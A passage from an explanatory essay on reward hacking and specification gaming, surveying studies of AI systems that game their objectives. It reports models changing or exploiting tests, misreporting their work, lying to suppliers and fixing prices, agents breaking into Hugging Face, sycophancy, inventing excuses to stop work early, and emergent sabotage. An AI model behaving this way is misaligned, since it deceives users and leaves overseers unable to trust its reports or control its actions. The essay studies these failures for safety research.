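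Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested had light tails. If the errors were independent, this should rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that the errors are not independent, because features that inflate the proxy score also make an answer worse. For example, padding an answer raises its score under a reward model that favors length, but also makes it tiresome to read.

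### Later measurements

The original experiment used models from the GPT-3 family, and the gold model was itself a proxy for people. It had the same architecture as the proxies, so it may have made some of the same mistakes, which would have gone unnoticed. The experiment also could not detect the harm that results when human raters approve of the wrong things.

Later research broadly supports the pattern. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports similar declines even for direct preference optimisation and related methods, which train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The survey also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

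*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examines a newer kind of judge, a language model that generates its verdict as text. Judges that reason before answering did better on fixed test sets than judges that answer at once, but they usually did worse when researchers used them to train another model. Partly trained judges sometimes produced better results than fully trained ones. Increasing the judge's size helped, even when it was already larger than the model being trained.

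The findings about reasoning judges give some reason to doubt that better understanding will solve the problem. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does not by itself predict how well it withstands optimisation, as the fooling images had already suggested for photograph classifiers. But in these experiments too, a trained model supplied the "gold" verdicts, so the results do not show how far developers can train a current system before real users become worse off.

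### A geometric account of the turn

The curves show a steady climb turning into a decline, but not why it happens. Jacek Karwowski and colleagues offer an explanation in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They describe each policy by how often it visits each situation and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. The points for all possible policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces like a cut diamond. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so the true reward and the proxy each increase fastest in one fixed direction.

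A system that always raises the proxy as fast as possible starts by moving through the polytope in a straight line. If that line is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, the true reward rises too. Eventually the system hits a face and can't go straight on, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy most. This new direction may be more than 90 degrees from that of the true reward. If it is, each step along it raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

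A flat version of the safety and freedom example shows the turn in two dimensions. Let the true reward be safety plus freedom, let the proxy be safety alone, and let the limit be

2 × safety + freedom ≤ 9

with neither below zero. The system starts with no safety and 3 of freedom. It adds safety until it reaches the limit at 3 of each, and the true reward doubles from 3 to 6. To gain more safety, it must now give up two units of freedom for each unit of safety. It ends with 4.5 of safety, no freedom and a true reward of 4.5. The two rewards were 45 degrees apart throughout, but the system's path is about 108 degrees from the true direction once it follows the limit.

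This explains how a proxy can work well for a long time and then fail, even though the proxy, the goal and the relation between them haven't changed. The system has run out of ways to improve both the proxy and the goal at once. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the path may turn at many faces, and a series of small turns can look like the smooth curves that Gao and colleagues fitted. The account is exact only when frequencies can describe the whole task and the system climbs in this way. For a large neural network, it is at best an approximation.

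### Can anyone know the breaking point in advance?

To use any of these accounts to find where a proxy starts to fail, designers must already know a good deal about the goal. For the statistical results, they need the shape of the error's tail and how the error relates to the goal. For the geometric account, they need the angle between the true and proxy rewards, or at least a limit on it, which they could use to decide when to stop training. Maier and colleagues think nobody can have this information for a general-purpose system, because people can't write down its goal and so can't write down the error either.

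Developers can learn something about when a proxy will fail before it does, because people can often recognise a good outcome that they could not define. Developers can ask people to judge a sample of outputs as training proceeds, which gives a rough gold score, and Gao and colleagues showed that early measurements can predict later ones well. This method works best when the decline is gradual and affects typical outputs, as it was in their study.

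Sampling works much less well for rare failures. If one output in 1,000 is disastrous, a check of 500 outputs has about a 61% chance of finding none. Sampling also fails if raters cannot tell that an answer is bad, or if the system behaves differently when it expects a check. Data from the gradual part of the curve cannot reveal a method that the system has not yet discovered, as Yudkowsky's smile-seeking machine illustrates.

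## What AI systems have done when score and task came apart

Gao and colleagues could see a proxy fail because they used a second model to represent the goal. Most developers have only one score, so they learn that it has failed when somebody looks at what the system did.

### Boats, blocks and a robot hand

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case. Players of the video game CoastRunners try to finish a boat race ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent to maximize points, and it found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

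The problem persisted when human judges replaced the points. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a robot hand had to grasp an object while people watched through a camera and judged its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the picture as a visual cue.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman and dozens of co-authors, collects many similar stories from researchers who breed programs by simulated evolution. *Specification gaming* (2020), by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, draws on a catalogue of about 60 cases that they had compiled at DeepMind. The table includes two cases from Lehman's collection (the creature and the repair program) and one from DeepMind's (the robot arm).

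| System | Objective | Behaviour | What the objective omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing boat | Points for hitting targets | Circled in a lagoon | Finishing the race |
| Robot hand | Approval from people watching a camera image | Hovered in front of the object | Whether the hand held anything |
| Robot arm | Height of a red block's bottom face | Turned the block upside down | Whether the red block sat on the blue one |
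| Simulated creature | Speed over the ground | Grew tall and fell over | Being able to keep moving |
| Program that repairs software | A list with no numbers out of order | Returned an empty list | Keeping the numbers |

None of these systems understood the purpose of its task. The boat's training, for example, included nothing about people entering races to finish them. The cases therefore can't show whether a system that understood the purpose would behave better, or how common the problem is, since nobody counted the systems that did their tasks as intended.

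Krakovna and colleagues point out that flipping the block is a success if the aim is to test a learning algorithm, since the algorithm found a clever way to score, and a failure only if somebody wants the blocks stacked. They expected such failures to become harder to avoid, because a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

### The same games for small agents and language models

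In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues made the problem measurable by building small grid games with two scores. One is the reward the agent receives, and the other is a hidden score that records whether it did what the designers wanted. The small agents they trained raised the reward but did badly on the hidden score.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the games into text and gave them to four language models. The prompts showed the grid and listed the possible moves, but did not explain the aim of the game. These are the average scores of two of the models in three games.

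| Game | How the scores come apart | GPT-5-mini: visible, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: visible, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden short cut goes unpunished when no supervisor is present | 28.1, 13.4 | 25.8, 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every plant look watered | 13.3, 3.4 | 7.8, 3.8 |
| Boat Race | Stepping back and forth onto one arrow earns reward without completing a lap | 9.4, 12.7 | 24.1, 48.4 |

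The bucket works like the magazine cover that the household robot held in front of its camera. The other two games are harder to interpret. In Absent Supervisor, the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were not taking advantage of its absence. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. But looping scores no higher than racing. Models that Çağatan and Zhao later trained until they looped all the time scored about 22 points, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 24 by racing. GPT-5-mini was stuck in a loop that happened to earn points, but it did not get the highest score available.

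Withholding the aim of the game also seems to matter more than Çağatan and Zhao acknowledge. When they told a third model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, closing more than half the gap to the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without any explanation. They stress that 22 is still far below 48, but the two scores come from different models.

Training on the reward opened a gap between the visible and hidden scores. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These models did badly on both scores at first. In Boat Race, the visible score of the two largest rose to about 22 while the hidden score ended near zero. The models found the loop almost at once and never tried a full lap, so there were no full laps for training to reinforce. In Absent Supervisor, prompts that urged a model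 to explore delayed the same outcome but did not prevent it.

### Eight settings for language models

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested more realistic tasks in eight settings.

| Setting | Task | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help a customer, then share a link for rating the service | Leaving out the link more often with an angry customer than with a friendly one |
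| Data entry | Complete several written tasks, one of which is an empty file | Inventing an answer for the empty file without saying so |
| Email assistant | Tell the user which emails to read | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one about a rival Slack assistant |
| Sales | Record confirmed sales when there are too few to meet the quota | Meeting the quota with an invalid sale |
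| Easy coding | Write a program for a set of tests, one of which is wrong | Passing every test, including the wrong one |
| Hard coding | The same, with harder problems | The same |
| Revealed score | Answer a question after learning which wrong answer scores best | Choosing the wrong answer |
| Two actions | Choose between a bad action with a high reward and a good one without | Choosing the bad action |

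In the customer service and email settings, the rate is the difference between how often the model misbehaves in two situations. For example, a model that left out the link in 30% of conversations with angry customers and 10% of those with friendly ones would get a rate of 20%.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models that xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in 2025. All of them gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Even so, in one data entry run Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing. It read the script that would grade its work, which checked only the format of the answers, and then made up a summary.

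To see where the behaviour comes from, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further in reasoning, using reinforcement learning on material that included mathematics and coding problems. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. These increases are relative, so the 56% rise in DeepSeek's models would take a rate of 20% to about 31%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301% in the coding ones, which resemble much of the training.

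Part of this increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the original models could not get far enough in the data entry task to game it. A model that gets better at using a computer also gets more chances to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the companies' training runs either, so they can't say to what extent the models had practised similar tricks in training or had picked up a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

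Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models tested at two levels of effort gamed more often at the higher level, but for three of them the margins of error overlapped. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it.

Instructions helped more. When the prompt told models to skip any data entry task they could not do, the rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. When the prompt banned recording invalid sales, models almost never did so. Both kinds of instruction worked less well in the coding settings. A ban also works only if someone already knows the trick, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect bans to be less effective outside the laboratory.

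The coding settings may overstate the problem, because a programmer given an odd test might reasonably conclude that the customer wants the odd result. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some of their tasks may be ambiguous, but reply that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the task, which suggests that a model could work out the intended behaviour.

### Newer models and planted shortcuts

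In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on text games such as Wordle and Battleship. They planted a shortcut in files the model could access, and a program recorded whether the model used it. Depending on the game, the shortcut was the solution, a bug in the game's code, or a file of the opponent's private instructions that the model could read or add to. Each model did five runs of every game, playing it three times per run, and a run counted as gamed if the model used a shortcut at least once.

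| Model | Read the solution | Exploited a bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Changed what the opponent saw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.6% | 40% | 26.5% | 2.9% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
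| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest average of all twelve models, well below OpenAI's older o3 and GPT-5 Codex. But a model's average is a poor guide to how often it took any particular shortcut. GPT-5.4 never opened a planted solution, yet it exploited a bug in 28% of runs, though that is only seven of 25 runs, five for each of the five games with a planted bug. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom exploited a bug but used its opponent's files in about a third of runs.

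Some of these exploits may be innocent. The prompts told models to follow the rules of the game but did not say whether they could look at the files, so a model that opened one out of thoroughness would count as cheating. A weak model might also trigger a bug by accident. The bug in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, allowed a large disc on top of a smaller one, and a model could make that move because it had lost track of the rules. Roth and colleagues answer that models that used a shortcut once almost always used it again, and that some restated the rules before breaking them.

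In further experiments with five of the models, cheating mostly became more common as the games became harder. An explicit ban reduced cheating but did not end it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference overall, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under this pressure.

### Programs that pass the tests they can see

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to write 30 programs, ranging from a small data parser to the core of an operating system. The agents could run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set combined the features as a real user would, without adding anything to the written requirements. Zhao and colleagues measured

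gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of model, but Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, still had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

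One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up the stored result whenever it recognised a test. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that managed the run kept the version with the best visible score, which was the table.

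Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Most of the gap came from programs whose parts did not work together, such as a database that could join two tables and could group rows but failed when a query required both. Zhao and colleagues also call this reward hacking. The proxy did fail, since these faulty programs passed the visible tests, but the agent may have been unable to build the whole program rather than gaming the tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation.

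Adding visible tests of features in combination cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's gap grew by 25 points.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, studied attempts to cheat, including those that could not succeed. Gui gave nine models 20 repair jobs from three large software projects and removed every copy of the official repair from the environment. Nearly every model searched for an existing answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. In one run, the model wrote that it was probably in a benchmark and that such set-ups sometimes contain the answer.

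Claude Opus 4.8 was the clear exception. Gui's method flagged it on only one job, which involved build settings, and Gui considers what it did there ordinary engineering. In the ten jobs that did not come from Linux, Kimi K2.7 Code was also flagged only for the same action.

Gui lists which kinds of search each model tried on each job but not how often, and did not test OpenAI's models. Some of the listed searches, such as looking at installed software, could also have an innocent purpose on other jobs. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments that contained the answer. This would explain why they searched an environment that didn't, but Gui had no access to their training and could not confirm it.

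### Why the rates differ so much

These studies count different things. Roth and colleagues count a run of three games if the model cheats in any of them. If a model had a 5% chance of cheating in each game, independently of the others, the rate per run would be

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Gui counts unsuccessful searches, which a test of the finished work alone would not detect. A large gap in SpecBench may involve no cheating.

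The tasks also differ in how tempting it is to cheat. In the coding settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, no honest program could pass every test, and Gui chose jobs at the limit of what the models could do. The two jobs on which no model searched for the answer were among those with the most consistent results. A model that solves a problem easily has little reason to take a shortcut, so a model that looks honest on one test can look dishonest on a harder one.

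Developers may also have trained their models against particular tricks. Gui notes that people had earlier caught Claude models looking up official fixes, but thinks recent versions no longer do so. Low rates for newer models therefore show progress on the tricks that researchers test for, but are weaker evidence about other tricks, as GPT-5.4's results on solutions and bugs illustrate.

Better systems were expected to game more, but the evidence is mixed. Reasoning training increased gaming in all four pairs of open models, but stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, and some of the newest models had the lowest rates in the planted games.

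OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, provides evidence to the contrary. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours, when runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, to more than 270 hours, when they counted as successes. The cheating had made it hard to say how capable the model was.

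### Wider objectives

Passing a set of tests is a much narrower objective than bringing peace, but Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, has tried a broader one. In its simulation Vending-Bench, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year, with instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance.

Early in 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended the year with an average of about $8,000, more than any model before it. The model promised a customer a refund but kept the money, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. In a version with several competing machines, it also persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

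The bank balance does not measure honesty or fair competition, and the model gave up both when they would have cost it money. But an instruction to do "whatever it takes" comes close to permission. Andon Labs also saw signs that the model knew it was in a simulation, where no real customer would be denied a refund.

In a more serious case in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR judged that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

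### Comparison with smiles, peace and the planet

The compiler made of stored answers comes closest to the pattern in Bostrom's example. It scored far better than the honest attempt but could not compile a new program, an ability the visible tests did not check. The effect of difficulty also fits Bostrom's example. A machine that counts smiles has no reason to use electrodes while jokes are the easiest method, and similarly, the models that Gui studied mostly tried to solve the problem before they looked for the answer.

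However, the agents were much less single-minded than Bostrom's machine. In the data entry task, skipping the empty file meant failing the check, yet most models skipped it once the prompt allowed them to. A machine that only maximised its score would not have done so. In the games with planted shortcuts, most models didn't use the shortcuts in most runs. They may have failed to find some of them, but GPT-5.4 also passed up far more easy wins than a maximiser would.

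The harms also differ in scale. A false summary or a broken database is a nuisance, and the researchers could detect it because they had a second measure, such as the hidden tests. The break-in at Hugging Face is more troubling because the company had no part in the evaluation, just as the people who suffocate in Russell's ocean example have no part in the machine's plan. Switching off the machine in Russell's example would not undo any of the harm, but OpenAI was able to act against its agents after tracing the attack to them a week after it ended.

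## Whether systems that know what was meant still pursue the measure

A model that builds a compiler out of stored answers may have misunderstood the task, or it may have known what people wanted. The difference matters for two of the replies to Bostrom. Loosemore expects a machine that understands people to notice when its goal conflicts with what they meant, and to correct the goal. Turner argues that rewarding a measure does not make the measure a system's goal. To test these claims, researchers need to find out whether a model knows that a behaviour is unwanted, whether it still behaves that way, and whether the behaviour spreads to situations where nobody rewarded it.

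### What models say about their own cheating

METR tested this on two sets of tasks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). RE-Bench is a small set of hard problems in AI research, such as making a training program run faster, while HCAST covers a wider range of software work. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench (about 30%), but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST (under 1%). One possible reason is that RE-Bench lets the model read the whole scoring program.

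In one task, o3 had to write a faster version of a small program. Its solution found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out. It also interfered with the timing so that it looked extremely fast. When METR asked o3 after it had cheated whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times.

So o3 could recognise the behaviour as unwanted, but a model that rereads its work may only be judging it as an outsider would. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), by Redwood Research's chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt, raises this doubt about Claude Opus 4.5. The model kept inventing time limits as a reason to stop work early, and when Greenblatt questioned it, it agreed that it had been looking for an excuse. He thinks this admission probably reveals little more than another model could infer from the transcript.

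Instructions given beforehand provide better evidence, because the model can see them while it works. Greenblatt cites a cheating rate of about 20% for Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview on impossible tasks where the prompt clearly told it not to cheat. Earlier models had similar rates. A model can only cheat or fail on an impossible task, so the rate for ordinary work may be much lower.

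In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models on coding tasks where cheating was possible, and one of them, GPT-OSS 120b, often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. The absence of such remarks is little evidence that a model isn't cheating, though. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* describes an OpenAI study in which researchers penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to.

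These cases count against the idea that a system will do what was meant if it understands it, although Loosemore was describing a superintelligence that could redesign itself. They fit better with the view of Barnett, who wanted developers to use a model's judgement of outcomes as a standard. o3's condemnation of its own solution was the kind of judgement he had in mind. But Greenblatt finds that models are often poor judges of one another's work. A reviewing model tends to accept a misleading report unless he tells it which kind of cheating to look for.

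### Approval in place of smiles

The thumbs-up button is a chatbot's nearest equivalent to a count of smiles. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

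An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are

candid: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

Training rewards the candid answer when the weight w is below one third and the flattering answer when it is above. Near one third, a small change in w reverses which answer training rewards, even though both signals still measure the same things.

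OpenAI's automated test results were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had rewarded in training the update. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the test and trial results instead.

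The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In the same statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

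The quick withdrawal fits the view that people notice proxy failures and correct them, but the correction depended on OpenAI looking beyond the approval ratings. The episode also provides little evidence about what GPT-4o knew. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI does not mention in its account asking the model whether its answers broke those rules.

Two years earlier, people usually worried that RLHF would teach models to please their raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. People judged each model's work from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for an answer or ten for a program. The last two columns show how often they accepted incorrect work.

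| What training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before | Wrong work accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that a general model of people's preferences scored highly | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Answers that a model of judgements on this task scored highly | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs that passed two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct work hardly changed. The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed the judges' own tests, which the model had never seen. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at their tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

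The judges worked under time pressure, and the programming reward checked only simple cases, so it was likely to encourage programs that worked only on those. The study also doesn't show that the models knew their answers were wrong. If a model can't find the right answer, better presentation may be the only way to raise its score, and training can strengthen that habit even if the model doesn't intend to deceive.

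Current models are far more capable, but Greenblatt has the impression that their ability to make work look good is still improving faster than their ability to do good work. He sees this mostly on tasks that are hard to check. This is one person's experience, and he gives models harder and longer tasks than most users do.

### How far the habit spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about several ways to cheat, either through extra training documents or through hints in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew allowed these tricks. One trick was to end the program before any test ran, in a way that the testing software recorded as success.

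At about the same time as the model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it began to misbehave in unrelated tests. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of attempts, though nobody had rewarded it for sabotage. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow bad habit to much wider misconduct.

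The researchers then repeated the training with inoculation prompting, using a prompt that told the model cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, a figure that *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also cites.

The tasks and rewards were the same in both versions, and the model cheated in both. The versions differed only in whether the prompt permitted cheating, so neither the reward nor the cheating alone determined what the model learned. A plausible explanation is that models learn from human writing that cheating goes with other bad conduct. Rewarding a model for cheating against people's wishes may strengthen a general tendency to ignore those wishes, while rewarding it for cheating they have allowed may strengthen a tendency to do what the prompt permits.

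This supports Turner's claim that reward strengthens whatever computation produced an action, but it makes the claim less comforting, because rewarding a measure may produce something worse than an interest in the measure. Permission could hardly have such a large effect on a system that did not distinguish wanted from unwanted behaviour, so knowing what people meant may be part of what makes cheating spread into worse behaviour.

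Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. They averaged ten measures of misbehaviour into a score from 0 to 1. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would monitor it, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The five runs that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with permission to cheat scored about the same as runs that never learned to cheat.

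Other attempts have had different results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported low rates of misbehaviour on every test except the one about framing a colleague. A prompt that asked the model to cheat produced the highest average rate, contrary to Anthropic's result. Golechha and colleagues say the low rates and wide margins of error make this hard to interpret.

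Yudelson and Ivanov found that cheating spread to coding environments built differently from those in training, and that their models sought reward more often than before, but they did not find egregious misalignment. The spread from one form of cheating to another therefore looks easier to reproduce than the spread from cheating to sabotage. Nobody has established which differences between the models or the training explain this.

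### What permission changes

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on models that learn by imitating written answers. In one experiment, every example solution contained a trick that passed the visible test without solving the problem. They added a request for such a solution to each training prompt, then removed the request when they tested the model. The model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than one trained on the same solutions without the request.

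A simplified calculation suggests why. When a model imitates an answer, the change in a simple network is proportional to

1 − p

where p is the probability that the model would already have given that answer. Suppose a model would cheat 10% of the time in response to an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time if asked to cheat. The change is then proportional to 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The request already accounts for most of the cheating, so training has less left to teach.

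In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. None of the prompts made it cheat before training, but they still helped, so how much of the behaviour a prompt produces beforehand can't be the whole explanation. Small changes in wording also mattered. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

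Jose and Stastny asked whether a model could learn in advance that cheating was acceptable, so that later training would need no special prompt. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. Afterwards the model's answers endorsed cheating, including its own, and defended that position in debates. But when they trained it to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, worse than models not trained on the documents.

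Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct that they were meant to break. Documents could also create a new link. When some described cheats as people who judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat began to reason that way about ethical questions. The experiments covered only one model and one set of tasks, but they give a reason not to rely on a model's stated values. The model whose answers most favoured the view that cheating is compatible with good behaviour became the most misaligned after it learned to cheat.

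Permitting misbehaviour during training may also hide it without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models with inoculation prompts and found no misbehaviour on standard questions. The misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the one from training, even if the new prompt had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the models learned from answers they had written themselves, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method.

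Mixing good training examples with bad ones had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, so a developer who tested only those would have thought it safe. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

### One goal or a mixture of habits

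Greenblatt describes what current models pursue in general, based mainly on months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He once asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that it could start one operation before another had finished. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed. In its report, the model presented the old versions as a way to keep everything compatible. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the change, it said it had not.

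Greenblatt calls this pattern apparent-success-seeking, in which the model tries to look as if it has done well, sometimes at the expense of doing well. He suspects that much or most of the behaviour comes from a mixture of habits that earned reward in training, helped along by something like motivated reasoning. He does not think the model has a coherent plan to deceive anyone.

Two of Opus 4.5's habits fit this reading. It often declared a task finished just before it reached the limit on how much text it could handle at once, which would make sense if reaching that limit had lowered its reward in training. It was also reluctant to test whole programs, perhaps because training had associated failed tests with low reward. These habits likely have different causes, and neither requires a single goal.

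The model's readiness to confess doesn't settle the matter. A system determined to look successful would keep quiet, but one whose only goal was to do whatever training would reward might cheat and then admit it when asked, because training probably also rewarded honest answers to direct questions. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need situations where a habit and the reward lead to different actions, as in the test that Turner proposed. The results from planted shortcuts fit the mixture somewhat better, because GPT-5.4 took one kind of shortcut but not another.

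A mixture of habits could still be dangerous. Greenblatt worries that further training could lead more capable models to pursue apparent success over longer periods and by more drastic means, which could end with AI systems taking control. He also thinks developers will fix much of what he has seen. He estimates a 70% chance or so that these problems will have greatly diminished on tasks like his within a year, and about a 45% chance that they will have almost disappeared. He expects them to last longest in work that even experts find hard to judge.

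He acknowledges that in many of his examples it is unclear whether a model was avoiding part of the task or could not do it.

### Smiles, peace and the planet as tests

No published study appears to have given current models the three original requests and the means to carry them out, then recorded what they did. Asking a chatbot whether it would isolate everyone to bring peace would test only whether it knows that people would object.

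A better test would put a model in charge of a simulated country and score it on the number of violent deaths. The model could choose to confine people, and a hidden second score would measure how much freedom they had left. Researchers could compare a model asked simply to bring peace with one told to minimise violent deaths and one trained to minimise them. The existing evidence suggests that the model asked to bring peace would seldom confine people, because models game their tasks less when they have clear instructions about what people want. The evidence is less reassuring about a model that had been rewarded thousands of times for confining people, even if it could still explain why nobody wanted that.

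The result would be hard to apply to the real world, because a model that recognised the country as imaginary might treat confining its inhabitants as a move in a game. Claude Opus 4.6 showed signs of knowing that its vending machine business was a simulation.

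## Repairing the objective or limiting how hard it is pursued

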